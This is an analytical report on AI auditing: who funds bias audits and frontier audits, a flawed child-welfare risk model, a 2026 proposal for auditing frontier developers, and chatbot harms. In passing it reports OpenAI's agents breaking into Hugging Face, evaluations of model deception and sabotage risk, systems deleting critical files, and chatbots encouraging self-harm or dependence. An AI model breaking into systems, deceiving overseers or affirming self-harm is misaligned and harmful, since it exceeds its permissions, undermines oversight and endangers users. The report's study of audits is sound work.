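Most of this money does not pay for audits. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160m, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Two other grants are closer to auditing. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70m over two years, and its chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Epoch AI, which tracks and benchmarks models, is due to receive $68m over three years.

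Other foundations fund what they call public-interest AI. In the week of the Bletchley summit, ten of them announced a joint $200m initiative, with aims that included holding companies accountable for racial, social and economic bias. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* describes the ten as "collectively contributing more than $200 million", but Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* refers to foundations that "collectively have $200 million invested in this field", which would mean that much of the money was not new.

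In October 2025 ten foundations, six of them from the earlier group, launched Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* describes the $500m over five years as new investment in democracy, education, culture, work and security, with automated lending decisions included under security.

| Money | Amount | Period | What the figure counts |
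|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £66m | 2025/26 | Its whole budget |
| UK institute | £60m a year | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Planned budget, before the extra £120m |
| Fairness Innovation Challenge | Just over £465,000 | 2023 to 2025 | All its grants |
| Coefficient Giving | $168m | 2024 | Commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | 2025 | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1bn | 2026 (expected) | The same |
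| Public-interest pledge | $200m | None stated | Work on AI, perhaps including earlier grants |
| Humanity AI | $500m | Five years from October 2025 | New grants in five broad areas |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100m a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient alone expected to commit in 2026. Neither figure is for audits alone, so the ratio of funding for bias audits to funding for frontier audits could be quite different.

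### Whether anyone moved the money

None of these funders reports cutting one kind of work to pay for the other. Coefficient and the public-interest foundations mostly draw on different fortunes. Coefficient was increasing its giving to global health and farm animal welfare in 2026, so its AI safety funding did not grow by taking money from those causes. If Tuna and Moskovitz had never worried about frontier AI, the money would more likely have gone to such causes than to audits of hiring software.

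Some of the newer money would not exist without frontier AI. The bulletin expects the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, to give $250m to AI safety in 2026 after giving nothing in 2025. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the Associated Press reported. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of frontier developers is coming to depend on how highly investors value them.

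Public-interest funding probably rose too, but more slowly, so only its share of the total fell. Without the alarm about frontier models, the foundations might have pledged more. They might also have pledged less, because the alarm helped draw wide attention to AI.

Staff are harder to find than funding. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent, and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A statistician who audits benefits systems could learn to test frontier models and earn more. New funding for frontier work could therefore draw auditors away from bias work even if every bias budget stayed the same. This kind of displacement is plausible, but the figures above would not show it.

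Audits of deployed systems also have closer competitors for foundation money. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the shared fund's first grants, made in May 2026, which paid for policy research, advocacy, journalism, guidance for universities and a programme of public discussions in libraries. None of the grant descriptions mentions auditing a particular system, although some grantees might conduct such audits.

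The MacArthur Foundation's separate round, *$10 million to advance AI by and for people*, includes $2m for the AI Now Institute's work on national security. That is four times what AI Now received from the shared fund for work on labour, climate and government. Of these grants, it comes closest to a move towards frontier concerns. But the work still concerns present-day harm, because AI Now objects that armed forces are adopting unreliable models.

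### Counting audits in the Global South

The shortage is much worse in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, July 2026) found fewer than 20 published outside audits and assessments of deployed systems in all these regions over the past decade. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone, mainly in welfare, health, education, justice and policing. By contrast, Britain had 524 firms selling some form of AI assurance in 2024.

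The two main figures do not give a rate of coverage, because the 234 algorithms are from one region and the audits are from five. The researchers who compiled the list of algorithms often could not tell whether a system was still in use. Three of the audits tested commercial face or speech recognition on Indian users, not government systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found no full published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean.

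The work that does exist has found serious faults:

- In Argentina, researchers at the University of Buenos Aires reconstructed a system that predicted teenage pregnancy in the province of Salta, and found contaminated training data.
- Also in Argentina, court-ordered experts found that Buenos Aires had used a facial recognition system for fugitives to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. A judge declared the system unconstitutional in 2022.
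- In Brazil, Eticas, the auditing organisation behind the paper, examined Robot Laura, which warns hospitals that a patient is deteriorating. Among patients aged 18 to 39, its alerts were right for 68% of the men it flagged but only 39% of the women. It also missed disproportionately many real cases among women of that age.

Eticas has also done 13 lighter assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region with GIZ, the German development agency. It found problems in every system, many of them cheap to fix early. For a Ugandan program that estimates coffee yields from photographs, it recommended improving the gender balance of the training data and removing farmers' identities before any release. Developers cooperated willingly, but those who followed the advice received no certificate or advantage in winning contracts.

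### The child-welfare model

The institutions that commissioned the most instructive audit never released it. In 2019 and 2020 Eticas examined a national system that scored 3.9 million children for risk in a Latin American country that Eticas cannot name. The system used 280 variables from seven government sources, including school and criminal records. Each month it gave local childhood offices in pilot areas a list of children to prioritise, drawn from the top 5% of scores.

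The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, although officials described the score as the child's risk of vulnerability. The developers had tried five possible targets and chosen the one the model could predict best. Many abused children never enter such a programme, because there are too few places, a judge decides otherwise or the agency never hears of them. The model therefore gave higher scores to children who resembled the agency's past cases.

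Its main reported measure was an AUC of 0.94. AUC, or "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks people. If one child who was later separated and one who was not were picked at random, the model would give the first child the higher score about 94 times in 100. But at the threshold that triggered an alert, the model flagged only 73% of the children who were later separated. A caseworker who read 0.94 as "94% accurate" and set aside every unflagged child would have missed more than a quarter of the children who were later separated.

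Separation was also rare, affecting about 3 children in 1,000. As an illustration, with round numbers that do not come from the audit, suppose the system scores 100,000 children. About 300 are true cases, and the system flags the top 5%, or 5,000 children. It catches 73% of the 300, which is 219, so the share of alerts that are right is

219 / 5,000 = 0.044, or about 4%.

The other 4,781 alerts are wrong, and the system misses 81 true cases. Flagging 5,000 children at random would catch only about 15, so the model is still far better than guessing. Whether 4% is good enough depends on what follows an alert. Offering help to a family that did not need it does little damage, but an investigation that could end with the state taking a child away might do a great deal.

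Strictly speaking, the rarity of an event does not inflate the AUC, although Galdon Clavell and Magaard say it does. The AUC compares one case with one non-case, however common cases are. Their practical advice is still right, because a model with a high AUC can still miss children it should flag and raise a large number of false alarms.

The audit also found that the model gave Indigenous children higher risk scores than other children, although its developers had deliberately left out Indigenous status. Scores rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, so the model was partly detecting poverty. It gave foreign children lower scores, probably because many had no national identity number and so left few records. Every month it also scored children without parental information, although its developers had excluded such children from training and testing.

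No capability evaluation would have found these problems. No AI safety institute would have selected the system, because it was a statistical model built for one ministry, not a frontier model. Further tests of its ability would not have helped much either, because the AUC was already such a test and the model passed. The faults lay in the choice of target, the alert threshold and the children missing from official records. To find them, an auditor needed the country's own data and some knowledge of how its child protection agency worked.

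### How well the paper's claims hold up

Galdon Clavell and Magaard have a commercial interest in the subject. Eticas sells audits through a company and publishes research through a charity, and Galdon Clavell is president of a professional association for algorithm auditors. The paper discloses all this. It does not describe a systematic search for audits. Outsiders cannot check the child-welfare findings because the report remains confidential.

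The count is also hard to reproduce. The paper describes six published audits that clearly fit its strict definition, yet gives a strict total of "roughly ten to fifteen". That total excludes Eticas's own 13 assessments and more than a dozen by GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory. Counting each of those would bring the wider total above 20. Still, even 40 would be a tiny number compared with the number of systems in use.

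The paper is less reliable on rich countries. It reports that fewer than 5% of employers covered by New York City's law published a bias audit, but the Cornell researchers could not tell how many of the employers they checked were covered.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard direct their sharpest criticism at the new government institutes: "The institutions built to govern AI's future have no tools for AI's present." They describe bodies with average budgets of $10m, designed to study only frontier models and with no mandate to monitor systems after release. This description does not fit the British institute well. Its £66m budget is worth nearly $90m, while eleven institutes averaging $10m would have only $110m in total. Its founding paper included plans for tests after release, and even the narrower mandate that Kyle (2025) described to MPs includes fraud and child sexual abuse, which already have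 victims. In the United States, NIST's separate ARIA programme tested applications with ordinary users.

A narrower version of the charge is right. Neither the British nor the American institute audits the programs that allocate welfare or score children, and nothing in their current mandates suggests they will. In the United States and Europe, courts, regulators, universities and journalists do some of that work. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that much of the Global South lacks these other checks, so institutes that study only frontier models leave more of it undone there.

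The dates suggest that frontier auditing did not displace this work. The child-welfare audit was finished in March 2020, more than three years before the Bletchley summit, and its commissioners suppressed it for reasons that cannot have involved frontier auditing. All six published audits date from 2021 or 2022, when such work was already scarce.

Those six audits are too few to establish a trend, but their dates could also fit the displacement claim. The paper names no published audit in the strict sense from after 2022, and displacement would predict a fall to zero just as frontier auditing took off. However, the Inter-American Development Bank paid for Robot Laura's audit under its own programme, and lighter work continued, including GobLab's assessments and those Eticas made with GIZ until 2026. Amnesty International also tried to audit an Indian welfare system but failed because it could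 not get access.

Whether audits in the Global South lost funding to frontier AI or were simply neglected depends on who would otherwise have paid for them. The obvious candidates are the governments and development funders that buy the systems. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25bn up to 2028, with less than 0.5% for oversight and governance. About a dozen institutions spend an estimated $350m to $600m a year on AI for development, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. These funders had mostly never set aside money for audits, so they did not divert it to virus trials.

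### Making funders pay for evaluation

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* therefore proposes that whoever funds an AI system should require an independent evaluation proportionate to the system's power over people, and pay for it from the system's own budget. Evaluators should measure effects on people and consult the communities concerned. The contract should guarantee in advance that the findings will be published, which would have prevented the silence over the child-welfare audit.

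One per cent of the estimated spending on AI for development would be $3.5m to $6m a year. At the Fairness Innovation Challenge's maximum of £130,000 (about $175,000) a project, that would pay for 20 to 34 projects a year, more than the paper found in a decade. This estimate is rough because costs vary by system and country, but it supports Galdon Clavell and Magaard's claim that expense does not explain the shortage.

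There is a precedent in medicine. In 2005 the editors of medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and registrations on the main American database tripled within two years. The editors could impose this rule because researchers needed to publish. Development funders have similar power over the ministries and companies that want their money, but they have a reason not to use it, because an unfavorable audit embarrasses the funder as well as the ministry.

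The Buenos Aires case shows that funders are not the only route. The remedy would also suit Eticas very well, because it would create customers for firms that do this work. That is more a reason to insist on open competition and local auditors, which the paper also supports, than to reject the remedy.

New public-interest money will not fill the gap by itself. Humanity AI (2026) opened a $10m call for community-led projects in September, but only US-based non-profits could apply. Current AI launched at the Paris summit with $400m. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say it has so far funded mainly research, advocacy and other work short of audits, and does not require independent evaluation.

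Frontier auditing and this remedy would compete very little for money, since the remedy would be funded from the budgets for deployed systems. They could compete for a few technical specialists, though the child-welfare audit needed statistics and local knowledge more than experience with large language models. The bigger danger is that a funder treats one kind of audit as a substitute for the other. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200m partnership to support health, education and economic programmes in poorer countries, partly with credits for using Anthropic's models. A frontier audit could check the safety of the model behind a clinic's chatbot, but someone would still have to test whether the chatbot correctly interprets how patients in that district describe pain.

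## The 2026 proposal for auditing frontier developers and the harms it covers

A frontier audit can protect people from a present-day harm only if the auditor looks for that harm. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues, who gave the fullest definition of frontier auditing, also proposed a list of risks for such audits to cover. The list is broader than critics of the Bletchley summit would probably have expected. It includes intimate images made without consent, emotional dependence on chatbots and self-harm, but it hardly covers discrimination.

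### Four categories of risk

The proposal concentrates on risks where a company's action or inaction can lead directly to harm, in four categories:

- Intentional misuse: malicious people use a model for cyberattacks, weapons, disinformation or fraud, or to make sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented.
- Unintended behaviour: a system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files.
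- Information security: someone steals or sabotages a model, or gets hold of customers' data.
- Emergent social phenomena: harm grows out of people's dealings with an AI system, as when a user becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot, develops psychosis or gets help with self-harm.

Many of these harms already have identifiable victims, so the charge that frontier auditors care only about speculative catastrophes does not fit this proposal. Discrimination, however, is not among the examples in any category. The closest reference is in the glossary, where Brundage and colleagues list "biased outputs" as a form of unintended behaviour, provided the behaviour is serious enough to risk large-scale harm. An auditor could cite that entry to justify testing for discrimination, but could also easily leave it out, much as developers can under the EU's Code of Practice.

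### The check against 300 incidents

To test the list, Brundage and colleagues compared it with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. The four categories covered every incident except two kinds. Some did not involve frontier AI, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, which are highly capable but not general-purpose. Others did not cause very significant harm, such as the invented citations in a book about machine learning. The paper does not give the number of incidents of either kind, so readers cannot tell whether the list covers nearly all of the 300 or, for example, only half.

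The database is also a poor guide to discrimination because it includes only harms that somebody noticed and reported. A job applicant rejected by a biased program usually doesn't know that the program was biased.

Either of the two exceptions could exclude a harm that falls mainly on one group. Under the proposal, a general-purpose system counts as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. The proposal doesn't cover companies that only build on someone else's model, and these include most suppliers of hiring tools. A model can also stop counting as frontier while a landlord or employer is still using it, although an audit of the developer as a whole might still include it.

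The severity filter is harder to judge. Suppose a chatbot advises women to ask for slightly lower salaries than men with the same experience, and 2 million women each lose $500 a year by following the advice. An auditor who considered the cases one at a time might discard them all as minor. Together they come to

2,000,000 × $500 = $1,000,000,000 a year.

Averaged over 100 million users, the same loss would look like only $10 each.

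The phrase "large-scale harm" could easily include a billion dollars lost in small amounts. But in the check against the database, incidents were judged one at a time, which encourages the narrower reading that each incident must be large by itself. An instruction to add up small harms within each group would fix this with little extra work.

Brundage and colleagues also leave out structural risks, such as economic upheaval or people gradually losing skills because they rely on AI. They do not oppose auditing these risks, and they accept that someone could support the rest of their proposal with a different scope. That concession is important because nothing in their rules on access or independence requires an auditor to ignore discrimination.

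### What the auditor can measure against

Under the proposal, auditors would judge a company's conduct by its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. The scope of those policies and laws therefore matters nearly as much as the list of risks. Brundage and colleagues rate them as follows:

| Category | Company policies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
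|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partly included | Partly included | Fully included |
| Unintended behaviour | Partly included | Partly included | Fully included |
| Information security | Fully included | Fully included | Fully included |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partly included | Not included | Partly included |

The two American laws omit only one category, the one that includes emotional dependence and self-harm. The EU rating for misuse seems too high, because that category includes AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which the Code's four compulsory risks do not cover.

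Where the law sets no rules, an auditor has to rely mainly on what the company has promised. If a company claims only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system", to use the paper's example, verifying that claim achieves little. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to apply informal good practice as well. There is not yet much settled practice for emotional dependence on chatbots.

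### Chatbots and self-harm

Families have brought a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The families allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who later took their own lives. In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to chatbot companies to demand safeguards, including outside audits for sycophantic and delusional answers.

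The proposal covers these cases by name, but auditors at the time mostly did not look for them. In a survey of practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that assessors with access to non-public information concentrated on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by models. They usually had a few weeks at most, sometimes only days, and tended to test single uses of a system instead of extended use. In two of the more thorough examples, the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and outsiders commented on how OpenAI had assessed the risks of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Neither review could have been expected to detect harm to a teenager who confides in a chatbot every night for months.

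Simple arithmetic shows why the length of use matters. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 1,000 messages, at random. An auditor who sends 200 messages has a chance of seeing at least one such answer of

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

A user who sends 50 messages a day for 100 days has a chance of more than 99%. An auditor can narrow that gap by sending more messages, but only if the rate stays the same.

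Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that testing a chatbot with prompts may not reveal the harms it causes. A personalised chatbot adapts to a user's earlier conversations, so its behaviour can drift in ways that no test with an empty memory will reproduce. The same sentence may also affect a person differently after months of use. This is a position paper with no new experiment, so it cannot show how often such drift does harm, but it explains why an auditor could run a very large number of prompts and still miss the cases now before the courts.

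The proposed audits would help only partly. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend the lowest level as the minimum for all frontier AI. It involves a few weeks' work on one system, mainly testing for dangerous capabilities such as hacking, biology and manipulation. Their example of a finding is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The second level, their near-term goal for the leading developers, takes months and adds staff interviews, internal documents and information about past incidents. An auditor looking for users' dependence on a chatbot would probably need at least the second level, along with users' complaints and a study of long-term users.

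Even if a developer did well in an audit, products built on its model would remain unchecked. Neumann and Singh imagine a company that provides a mental health chatbot for its staff. A worker types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The system retrieves the worker's messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, and the company receives a formal report on someone who was briefly stressed. The language model only writes the sympathetic reply, so an audit of its developer would probably find nothing wrong. This hypothetical case shows that a safeguard against self-harm can cause harm when someone connects it to an employer's records.

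### Grok's sexualised images

In early 2026 people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to create sexualised images of real people, mostly women, without their consent. Cha, citing the BBC's coverage, gives the episode as a case of AI generating child sexual abuse material. Brundage and colleagues include both kinds of image in their list. They had surveyed the field before the scandal, so they probably did not add either kind in response to it.

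This harm is concentrated on one group, and many individual cases would look minor compared with a cyberattack on a power grid. The proposal names it, so the severity filter does not remove it. Discrimination would have had similar protection if the proposal had named it too.

It is less clear whether an audit would have prevented the images. Testing Grok's language model for knowledge of weapons would have revealed nothing about them, since they came from an image tool connected to a social network. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may examine a company's best-known system and miss a riskier one, and that enabling a new tool or relaxing a filter can make earlier findings obsolete. They therefore propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically after a significant change. Under such an audit, xAI's new image feature should have prompted another review.

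But participation is voluntary, so xAI would first have had to agree to the audit, and Brundage and colleagues list it among the developers whose record with outside assessors is uneven. SB 53 would not have made up for a refusal, because the images fall well outside its definition of a catastrophe.

### What both kinds of auditor need

The case for complementarity rests mainly on the conditions auditors need to do their work, and less on the list of risks. Someone who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm and someone who sends it thousands of matched CVs to test for bias may both break the company's terms of service, and either could lose their account or be sued. Brundage and colleagues want legislators and developers to protect good-faith testing from account bans and lawsuits. They also suggest that companies promise not to retaliate and open reporting channels for a wide range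 of harms. These measures would help bias researchers even if frontier auditors never ran a fairness test.

Both kinds of auditor also need to be independent of the company that pays them. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25m for auditing and $27m for consulting, so an honest bad report could have lost the firm both fees. Employers in New York City also choose and pay their own bias auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite only a few experiments on alternatives. In one of them, Esther Duflo and three other economists studied audits of factory pollution in India. When auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central pool, and their readings were checked, they reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. Regulators could apply the same arrangement to bias audits or frontier audits.

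The proposal would also create a body to inspect auditors and withdraw their credentials, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Bias auditing could use a similar body, since New York City's officials missed many faults in the audits they reviewed.

The two fields also share people and ideas. The paper builds openly on earlier work on algorithm audits. Its 48 authors include Anka Reuel, who led the study of developers' social-impact reporting, and Charlotte Stix, who tried in 2021 to reconcile near- and long-term concerns. Several authors work for organisations that carry out frontier assessments and would benefit from more demand for them. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it has little bearing on whether auditors need legal protection.

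Sharing has limits, however, because the legal protection would apply only to people who follow established best practice. If accredited experts write those standards for themselves, a teacher or a tenants' group might not qualify. Auditors also differ in the access they need. A frontier auditor may want a version of the model without safeguards, or a view of its internal workings, while a bias auditor mostly needs to know who used a system and what happened to them.

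The proposal could itself cause some displacement. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessments of frontier AI. To expand that workforce quickly, they suggest training academics, including graduate students, who could use the income. University researchers also do much of the published work on bias, so recruiting them as auditors could draw people away from that work.

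Money is less of a problem. A frontier audit at the lowest level might cost $300,000 to $600,000, by the proposal's very uncertain estimate. The top of that range is close to the total that Britain's Fairness Innovation Challenge spent on its four projects. But developers would usually pay for frontier audits, directly or through a levy, and few of them would otherwise have spent the money checking hospital or university software.

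Another danger is that the public will misunderstand what an audit shows. Accountants speak of an "expectations gap" because people often wrongly think a clean audit guarantees that there is no fraud. An employer might likewise see that auditors have approved the model behind a hiring tool and assume that the tool is fair. Brundage and colleagues want every report to list the risks the auditor examined and those the auditor left out, but employers may not read the list.

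### Who chooses the questions

A frontier audit could be independent, thorough and honest and still give affected people no say in what it examines. The proposal gives them some role. Auditors may see users' complaints, experts from civil society can join an audit team, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation on the oversight board. Brundage and colleagues think that auditors owe a duty to users and the wider public as well as to the client.

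None of this lets a community add a question to the auditor's list. Under the proposal, a developer would have set opportunities to correct errors in draft findings, supply more evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions, and remaining disputes could go to arbitration. People who say a system has harmed them would have no equivalent right.

Confidentiality makes this harder to correct, but the need for it varies by risk. A test of whether a model can help build a virus may contain dangerous information, so there is a strong reason to keep its questions and answers secret. Private conversations about suicide also need protection, but the decision to look for emotional dependence can be made public. An auditor could publish a proposed scope for comment before starting work, without revealing any test question or user's message.

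Another argument for leaving audits to experts is democratic. Brundage and colleagues cite polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to self-assessment by companies, and even to direct testing by the government. But people who want experts to run the tests may still want to help choose what they test for.

### Audits led by users and communities

Some researchers start with the people affected. WeAudit, developed by Wesley Deng and colleagues, is a system that lets users examine AI outputs together and report harms in a form developers can act on. Cha sees it as part of a wider movement in which users find problems that professional auditors overlooked.

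The work in Hawai'i shows what such users might notice. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools on O'ahu. The state requires its public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many of the teachers were already using AI to plan lessons. Half of them had come across bias in its output. One had asked ChatGPT to organise traditional stories for the school year and found that it had confused two tales about the demigod Maui.

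The researchers also showed the teachers a maths puzzle that a chatbot had written for ten-year-olds in Honolulu, in which Malia, Leilani and Kai pick pineapples. The puzzle would have passed a test for slurs or hostile language, but teachers objected to the pineapples. Visitors associate the fruit with Hawai'i, while many Hawaiians associate it with plantations and colonisation. The teachers would have preferred taro, a crop that their pupils know.

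The puzzle has another fault, which anyone could have found. If Kai picks K pineapples, then

K + 2K + (2K + 4) = 28,

so K is 4.8, and no child picks 4.8 pineapples. An outside auditor can check the arithmetic, but it takes local knowledge to see what is wrong with the fruit.

The teachers then sketched tools they would find useful. They wanted to know where an answer came from and whether it reflected a Western or a Native Hawaiian account of events. Some wanted to trace the genealogy of a source, which matters in Hawaiian tradition and goes further than an ordinary citation. An expert designing a tool for every school in the United States probably would not have thought of that.

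The evidence is limited because the researchers chose examples of poor cultural representation and showed them to the teachers, who could then be expected to come up with more. Zhao and colleagues warn that the particular harms and designs may not apply elsewhere. Four short workshops also cannot show how often a model makes these mistakes, or whether it makes them more often about Hawai'i than about Ohio. Measuring that would require a systematic test based on the teachers' complaints.

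Cha adds that members of a community do not always agree on what counts as harm. One person may find an answer thoughtful while another from the same ethnic group finds it patronising, and someone who at first enjoys recommendations of traditional food may later find them stereotyped. An impact ratio cannot capture these differences because it treats each group as a single unit. Cha would let users mark an answer as harmful during a conversation, see how others have described similar problems, and revise their own judgement later.

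This approach puts a burden on the people it is supposed to help. Users whom a system serves poorly must keep correcting it and may have to reveal their ethnicity or income to explain what went wrong, while users it serves well have little to report. Those who do report faults cannot be sure that anyone will act on them. As Cha points out, the company decides whether to fix a fault, so it can collect complaints for years without fixing anything.

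User-led audits also depend on people recognising that something has harmed them. Rejected job applicants often cannot do this, and someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may value it more than any other user. No outside community can examine a model before its release unless the developer allows it.

The two approaches could complement each other here. A user group might document that a chatbot becomes more possessive after several months. A frontier auditor with access to complaints and internal records could then check how common this is, when the company learned of it and what it did. The proposal already gives auditors most of the access they would need, but it does not require them to follow up on a community's report.

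### How the AI Safety Index grades current harms

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, now grades companies on present-day harms too. For its July 2026 index, seven experts examined nine developers in six areas. Current harms account for nine of the 37 indicators. Two of the nine are new, one on how companies respond to major safety incidents and the other on military use. Here are the grades for current harms beside those for two areas closer to traditional frontier concerns:

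| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | C− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F | F |
| xAI | F | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Companies with better grades for risk assessment also tend to have better grades for current harms, the opposite of what we would expect if testing for dangerous capabilities came at the expense of work on present-day harms. The correlation between the two sets of grades is about 0.6 when the letters are converted to the index's own numerical scale. This is only modest evidence, because the index covers nine companies, the same experts graded both areas, and rich companies can afford to do more of everything. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI score somewhat worse on current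 harms than on risk assessment, as the displacement claim would suggest, but Anthropic and all three Chinese companies score better on current harms.

The heading "current harms" also covers less than it seems to. The other seven indicators are four sets of public benchmarks, protection against retraining that removes a model's safeguards, watermarks and user privacy. None is specifically about discrimination, although one benchmark collection, Stanford's HELM Safety, includes the social-bias test BBQ. A company could therefore earn a good grade without anyone testing how its models rank job applicants. The Future of Life Institute relies on public evidence and companies' survey answers, so it cannot check private records as an auditor would.

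### The White House commitments

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December. The deadline puts into practice a voluntary accord that the six companies signed with President Trump in September.

The promise to hire an auditor leaves open what the auditor will examine. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone knows whether the standards include self-harm or intimate images. Discrimination seems the least likely of the present-day harms to be included, given the administration's campaign against disparate-impact liability.

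A company and its auditor could still agree to cover more than the standards require, but the public might not find out, since such contracts are usually confidential. Brundage and colleagues want standard, published terms, partly to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Published terms would also let a disability group or a parents' association see what the auditor had left out while there was still time to object.
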